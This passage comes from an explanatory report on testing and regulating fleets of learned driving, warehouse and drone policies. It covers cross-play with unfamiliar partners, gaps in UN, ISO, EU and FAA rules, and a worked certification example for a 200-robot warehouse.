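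In another experiment, Chang and colleagues had 38 unfamiliar driving programs, 18 of them from self-play, each drive one car through SPACeR traffic. However, the purpose was to grade the programs, and the main result was that the grades matched those from recorded traffic less closely than grades from CAT-K traffic did. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that SPACeR cars react more, though noisier grades would also match less closely.

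No live drivers took part in the HR-PPO, 30-minute or SPACeR experiments. Cornelisse and Vinitsky accept that only real driving can fully show whether a policy is compatible with people, and they suggest testing policies with human drivers in virtual reality as an intermediate step.

Testing a policy among recorded drivers can make it look worse than it is, because they never brake to avoid a crash. It can also make the policy look better than it is. Recorded drivers do not react when a car hesitates, so the test cannot reveal a standoff in which each driver waits for the other. Training against recordings can also improve a policy's results in tests that use them. Policies that Cornelisse and colleagues trained this way had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3 per cent among recorded drivers, but 0.8 to 1.2 per cent among copies of themselves.

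### The reply from pure self-play

Supporters of pure self-play can argue that human data is unnecessary if the training partners vary enough. Gigaflow gave each driver a random style that the others could not observe. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe the resulting policy as realistic compared with human driving, although it never trained on human data. If people's habits fall within the training mixture, the policy has in effect trained with them. It has also trained with reckless drivers, who may not appear at all in half an hour of recorded human driving.

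The experiments with human data do not refute this argument, because they compared their methods with a weaker baseline than Gigaflow: self-play with simpler rewards and no random styles. Gigaflow's collision rate of 0.43 per cent in Waymax is not directly comparable with the 2.0 per cent (at fault or not) of the policy with 30 minutes of human data. The cars around Gigaflow's could slow down for a vehicle ahead, while the other policy was tested among recorded cars, which cannot react.

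Because one network controls all of Gigaflow's drivers, they can still share habits that their random driving styles do not change. Gigaflow's mirrored maps do not solve this, because all the cars in a mirrored world see the same map, whereas other-play would show each car a different version of it.

The self-play cars in Tartu also trained with varied driving styles, yet those on the main road often gave way to cars from the side road. A human driver who waited at the give-way line on the side road, as the law requires, could have faced a main-road car that was also waiting.

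A policy for roads with human drivers is probably best trained with both human data and random driving styles and faults. A small amount of human data is easy to get and can teach the policy habits that designers overlook. Random styles and faults prepare it for behaviour missing from the data. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest adding drivers that fail to notice others, as Gigaflow does, to make their policies more cautious.

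### When the strangers are other fleets

Hammond and colleagues argue that two self-driving cars on the same road have nearly the same goal, because a collision would harm both far more than risky overtaking could benefit either. Cars from different makers can still fail to coordinate if they have learned different conventions.

How often this matters depends on the size of each fleet. If maker i owns a share sᵢ of the cars and they meet at random, the proportion of meetings between different makers' cars is

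1 − Σᵢ sᵢ².

With four equal fleets, 75 per cent of meetings are between cars from different fleets. If one maker has 90 per cent of the cars and another has 10 per cent, only 18 per cent of meetings are mixed, but 90 per cent of the smaller fleet's meetings are with the larger one. An average over all cars would hide most of the smaller maker's difficulty.

Testing every combination also becomes laborious. Five makers with one policy each form 10 pairs. If each has two software versions on the road, there are 10 policies and 45 pairs, and a maker that retrains one version has to test it against the other nine.

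A maker can start testing without help from its competitors by training the same policy several times with different random seeds and having the resulting policies drive together. The Hanabi agents failed this test. Cornelisse and Vinitsky recommend it for future work on driving. Hu and colleagues reason that agents that fail it are unlikely to coordinate with agents trained by another method, let alone with people. Passing is weaker evidence that agents will coordinate with others, because the repeated runs share the same rewards and software defaults.

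If every maker penalised departures from how people drive in the same country, their cars could also learn similar conventions without any agreement between the companies. The HR-PPO, 30-minute and SPACeR experiments did not test this, and makers that weighted the penalty differently could still end up with different conventions. In the junction example, cars trained on identical human data would give way 8 per cent of the time with a weight of 0.01 and 78 per cent of the time with a weight of 1.

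Warehouse robots have no comparable human model, because people have no established way of driving a robot that carries shelves. The operator can instead impose the same traffic rule on both suppliers' robots or give each supplier its own zone. Robots that meet thousands of times could also learn one another's habits, an approach researchers study as ad hoc teamwork, but their policies would then keep changing after the operator approved them.

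In shared airspace, drones from different suppliers could follow a written rule, as crewed aircraft do when they meet head-on and both turn right. They could also announce what they are about to do. Hammond and colleagues note that agents with the same goal can coordinate if one announces its action and the rest adapt, provided they all take the message to mean the same action. If one supplier's drones use "passing on the right" to mean the sender's right and another's take it to mean the receiver's right, two drones that meet head-on would both move to the same side.

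## What should be required before deployment

A shared meaning for "passing on the right" helps only if somebody checks that each supplier's drones use it. Regulators and standards bodies already check cars, warehouse machines and drones, but nearly always one machine at a time.

### Road vehicles

The UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared method for validating vehicles. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

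Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides how much of the text to put into its own law. A country that cannot adopt the text must give its reasons in writing, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

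Both texts require a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor the vehicles after sale. The vehicle is judged against a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose their own method and doesn't presume that any method is better. That flexibility suits learned policies, but two manufacturers could pass with different failure rates.

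Authorities approve a type of vehicle rather than a fleet. Each car must obey traffic rules, avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic and, where necessary, bring itself to a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop. A car that stops after losing its communication link could satisfy this requirement even if a hundred others stop on the same road.

Governments are already discussing amendments, and GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes UN working papers, summarises several from October 2026. Britain suggests possible requirements for cars whose expected remote support does not arrive. Japan wants to examine systems in which one AI model does all the driving, because investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The Netherlands proposes regulating AI through the developer's procedures for data, testing and changes, so that each model update would not need a new approval. However,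 a retrained fleet could settle on a different convention even if its developer followed every procedure.

In 2022, the European Union adopted approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. The regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex calls for manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks in relevant scenarios throughout its life.

Two voluntary standards help developers build such an argument. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera missing a pedestrian in low sun. The developer sets an acceptable level of remaining risk and gathers evidence that the vehicle meets it. The standard includes some guidance on machine learning. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires an independently assessed safety case. It covers machine learning and later changes to the product but sets no pass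 mark for performance.

### Warehouse machines

ISO 3691-4, last revised in 2023, covers driverless industrial trucks, including mobile warehouse robots. It sets requirements for braking, speed, detecting people and preparing the areas where the trucks drive. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robot arms and the cells they work in, which can contain several robots, so it is relevant to sites with picking arms. Neither standard has a test for behavior that a fleet has learned.

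The EU Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of machinery includes several machines that work together as an integral whole, so it could cover a fleet. The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether that phrase covers a network whose weights no longer change.

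If a conventional scanner stops each robot for people and a learned policy only decides which robot goes first, the policy performs no safety function in this sense. It therefore does not require the outside assessment, even if it regularly causes traffic jams on the warehouse floor.

In its original form, the EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of machinery that needs third-party assessment. High-risk systems need a declared level of accuracy, human oversight and a new assessment after any substantial change that the supplier did not define and assess in advance. These requirements were originally due to apply to machinery from August 2027, so they did not yet bind machine makers in December 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and suppliers need to check the amended text for the new dates and the treatment of machinery. Cars and aircraft have their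 own safety laws, and the Act's high-risk requirements apply to them only through future rules under those laws.

### Drones

American rules normally limit a pilot to one drone at a time, and they require an individual waiver for flights beyond the pilot's sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. A proposed regulation, Part 108, would make such flights routine. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version, which was still under review on 3 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

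The FAA's proposed Part 108 would go further than most rules in regulating groups of drones. Its permits would limit fleet size, aircraft weight and the population density of the area below, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). One flight coordinator could oversee several aircraft, AirData reports. In some areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened this right-of-way rule for comment in January and that a later government audit found gaps in the agency's plans for preventing collisions between drones and crewed aircraft.

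In Europe, an operator who wants one pilot to fly many drones generally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment of the planned operation. The assessment can cover the whole group, but the operator has to supply the evidence about how the group behaves.

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the second issue of its machine learning guidance in 2024. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning with models that stop changing before approval. EASA left reinforcement learning, the method these multi-agent systems use, for later.

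ASTM F3269, a voluntary standard for aircraft, describes the aviation version of a shield: a monitor that watches a complex function and switches to a simpler recovery function before the aircraft leaves its safe limits. The standard applies however the complex function was developed, and retraining that function leaves the monitor unchanged. However, the standard bounds the behaviour of a single aircraft, and recovery manoeuvres by several aircraft at once could conflict.

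### The gap in the rules

| Rule | What it assesses | Learned policies and retraining | Predictability it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | a type of vehicle | allowed; treatment of updates under discussion | failure rate, with no set figure; conformity to traffic law |
| ISO 21448 | one vehicle's functions | guidance on machine learning; changes need new analysis | failure rate, with a target the developer sets |
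| UL 4600 | one product, using fleet data | both, through the safety case | whichever the developer claims |
| ISO 3691-4 | a truck and its surroundings | no specific test | bounded behaviour; some legibility from warning signals |
| ISO 10218 | a robot or a cell | no specific test | bounded behaviour |
| EU Machinery Regulation | a machine, or several working as one | some learned safety functions; substantial changes | bounded behaviour |
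| EU AI Act | one AI system | both, if high-risk | legibility to operators; declared accuracy |
| EASA guidance | one AI-based system | models fixed before use; not reinforcement learning | failure rate; some legibility |
| ASTM F3269 | one aircraft | any function that the monitor can override | bounded behaviour |
| Proposed Part 108 | an operation, with a limit on fleet size | no specific test | conformity to right-of-way rules |
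| EU drone authorisation | a planned operation | depends on the risk assessment | depends on the risk assessment |

The rules cover bounded behaviour best, although their limits usually apply to one machine. Several call for evidence about failures, but none sets a maximum failure rate for a whole group or requires fleets from different suppliers to pass a test together.

Legibility gets much less attention. Japan has proposed a lamp to mark self-driving cars, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70 per cent of people surveyed in four countries support a signal of this kind. The lamp would show pedestrians that software is driving, but not whether the car will give way. Where the rules cover conformity, they mostly require obeying public traffic law. No rule in the table requires a test of whether a trained group keeps to the roles and priorities of its own site.

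### Eight candidate requirements

The table lists requirements that would fill these gaps. Some extend existing proposals from one machine to a group. The last column marks the parts inferred from the evidence on trained groups.

| Requirement | Measure | Pass condition | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared group | number and density of agents, software versions, people and other fleets | tests pass across the declared range, and software prevents use outside it | the UN rules and UL 4600 use declared conditions; the group terms are an inference |
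| Proved limits | whether each assumption holds during use | a proof for the whole group, and automatic slowing when an assumption fails | ASTM F3269 for one aircraft; the group proof is an inference |
| Group failure rate | collisions and stoppages of the whole group | 95 per cent upper bound below the declared limit | inference |
| Conformity | share of encounters that depart from assigned roles and priorities | 95 per cent upper bound below the declared limit | Soulé and colleagues compare actual with assigned roles; the limit is an inference |
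| Unfamiliar partners | results with separately trained agents and with people new to the site | only slightly worse than with usual partners | Cornelisse and Vinitsky recommend part of this for research; requiring it is an inference |
| Shared fallback | the state of the whole site after every agent falls back at once | nobody in danger and no emergency route blocked | British and Chinese proposals cover lost support or links; the group drill is an inference |
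| Reassessment | earlier results that a change could invalidate | the group passes those tests again before full release | UL 4600 for one product; repeating group tests is an inference |
| Incident reporting | incidents together with distance or hours of use | complete reports by a fixed deadline | Consumer Reports for cars; adding harmless stoppages is an inference |

Two proposals support requiring the group's size to be declared before deployment. The FAA has proposed limits on fleet size, and Koopman and Cummings have called for extra permits for larger robotaxi fleets.

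The safety proof has to cover the agents' limits together, because a drone between two others may have no action that satisfies all of its limits. The proof also has to list each assumption, along with a sensor reading that would show the assumption is false. If no sensor can check an assumption, the operator needs a wider margin or a separate inspection.

Serious failures may be too rare to measure before approval, so an assessor can also track warning signs. The European Commission tested two such signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. These measures detect danger between two vehicles, so a warehouse operator would need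 others, such as the length of the longest queue, to detect a growing deadlock.

Consumer Reports wants each crash report to state whether the car was outside its approved conditions, had a system failure, began a minimal-risk stop or used remote assistance. It also wants companies to report the miles driven. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew its incident reporting in the United States for another three years, with fewer demands on companies. Fleet reports should also include large stoppages in which nobody was hurt.

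### A warehouse with 200 robots

An invented warehouse shows what the list would involve. It has 200 robots (150 from one supplier and 50 from another) and 40 human pickers. The site runs 16 hours a day, and each robot crosses a shared aisle 20 times an hour. The robots learned in simulation how to share the aisles. Each also has a conventional scanner that stops it when a person is too close.

The operator declares a group of 120 to 200 robots, with at most four per aisle and one software version from each supplier. It simulates the warehouse floor with 120, 160, 200 and 220 robots. The fleet passes if deliveries per robot with 220 are at least 90 per cent of those with 160, which would show that performance doesn't collapse just above the declared maximum of 200. The traffic software keeps a fifth robot from entering any aisle.

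**The proved limit.** A robot that travels at 2 m/s, responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s² needs 1.2 seconds and 1.4 metres to stop. A picker walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.92 metres in that time, so the robot's scanner must detect her at least 3.32 metres away, which is within its 4-metre range.

If dust reduces braking to 1.5 m/s², the required distance rises to 4.19 metres and the proof no longer holds. The robots therefore measure their braking at every hard stop. When braking falls to 1.5 m/s², the software limits speed to 1.8 m/s, which reduces the required distance to 3.68 metres. At a blind corner where a picker may first appear 1 metre away, even a robot with good brakes must slow to about 0.59 m/s.

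**Warehouse failure rates.** The operator declares a limit of one collision between robots per million aisle crossings. The fleet makes 64,000 crossings a day, so by the rule of three it must run for 47 days without a collision to show that it meets this limit. The operator also declares a limit of one major stoppage per 100 hours of operation, counting a stoppage as major when ten or more robots are blocked for over a minute. To show that it meets this second limit, the fleet must run for 300 hours without a major stoppage. That takes 19 days, which can be part of the same 47.

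The strength of the evidence depends heavily on whether the operator counts hours for each robot or for the whole floor. A fleet of 200 robots would reach 300 robot-hours after the floor had run for only 90 minutes, leaving little time for a jam to occur. Even 300 hours of whole-floor operation may overstate the evidence, because hours on the same day share the same orders and staff. An assessor should check that the test includes peak days.

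The site plan gives loaded robots priority over empty ones. Software checks 10,000 recorded encounters against this rule, and the fleet passes if the wrong robot goes first in no more than 80. With 80 such errors, the 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is just under 1 per cent. Lanes reserved for pickers need a stricter rule, so the software blocks robots from entering them.

**Unfamiliar partners.** If robots meet at random, 37.5 per cent of meetings are between robots from different suppliers. Each supplier trains its policy three times from scratch, giving nine cross-supplier pairings to simulate. In every pairing, the mixed fleet must complete at least 95 per cent as many deliveries as the suppliers' fleets do separately, without exceeding the stoppage limit.

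The fleet should also be tested for whether people can predict what its robots will do. Twenty newly trained pickers each watch 30 recorded encounters that pause two seconds before the robots meet, and predict which robot will give way. The fleet passes if at least 540 of the 600 predictions are correct; guessing would get about half right. If it fails, the supplier can add signals or simplify the priorities, then repeat the test with different pickers.

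If the network fails, each robot's first fallback is to stop where it is. Suppose there are 200 robots and each spends 1 per cent of its time on an emergency exit route. In a test of one robot at a random moment, the route would be clear 99 times in 100. If the robots' positions are independent, the chance that all 200 leave the route clear is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 per cent. A network failure would therefore block the route about 87 per cent of the time.

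The supplier changes the fallback so that robots on the exit route use their own sensors to move off it before stopping. The operator can calculate where every robot would stop if the fallback began at each of 300 randomly chosen moments in its records. If the route is clear every time, the probability of a blockage is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided that the calculation is right. Ten live drills with the network off test whether the robots stop in the calculated positions.

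After correcting one aisle on the map, the operator has to recheck the routes through it. Retraining either supplier's policy means repeating all the group tests, including the 47 days with extra supervisors watching the floor. An operator that retrained monthly would never finish the tests, because they take longer than a month. When introducing a retrained policy, the operator has to either switch every robot at once or treat the old and new versions as two fleets while they share the floor.

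Each monthly report lists contacts with people, collisions, major stoppages and failed assumptions. It also needs to give the hours of use for the floor and for all robots combined, which over thirty days are 480 hours and 96,000 robot-hours.

### Objections

Suppose the supervised test needs four extra people on each of two shifts, at €250 per person per day. Over 47 days it would cost €94,000, or €470 per robot, excluding the suppliers' simulations. A large operator can probably afford this. But a site with ten robots would make only 3,200 crossings a day, so it would need more than two and a half years to reach 3 million.

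Small sites could pool their records if they use the same software, group size and traffic rules. They could also avoid much of the testing by choosing a central planner or written priorities, because inspectors can read those directly. Learned coordination would then cost a small operator more than the alternatives. That seems fair, since the extra cost comes from having to run experiments to find out what the robots have learned.

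Delaying deployment can cause harm if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Waymo's record implies about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If another equally safe fleet were ready to drive 10 million miles a month, each month of delay would mean about 31 more injury crashes. This is a serious objection to any rule that requires all the evidence before the first journey.

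Authorities can shorten the delay before deployment by approving a fleet in stages. Proofs, simulations and fallback drills come first and can take weeks. Limited service can then provide data on failure rates, and authorities can permit larger groups as the evidence grows. The remaining delay is easiest to justify where one failure could affect the whole fleet, because a small pilot reveals least about such failures.

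A certificate may persuade people that a system is safer than the evidence shows. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent evaluation could become a documentation exercise. Some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no specific assessment, according to a British paper on GlobalAutoRegs. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the UN rules a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

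Developers could also train their agents to pass the eight tests without making the agents safer in other situations. An independent assessor can make this harder by choosing some partners, layouts and drill times the developer has not seen. The certificate should state the group sizes, partners and causes of failure the tests covered, and lapse when the operator works outside those conditions. The warehouse's certificate would then cover a lost network with 200 robots on the floor, but not a power cut that also disables the scanners, or the 50 extra robots the operator hires for December.
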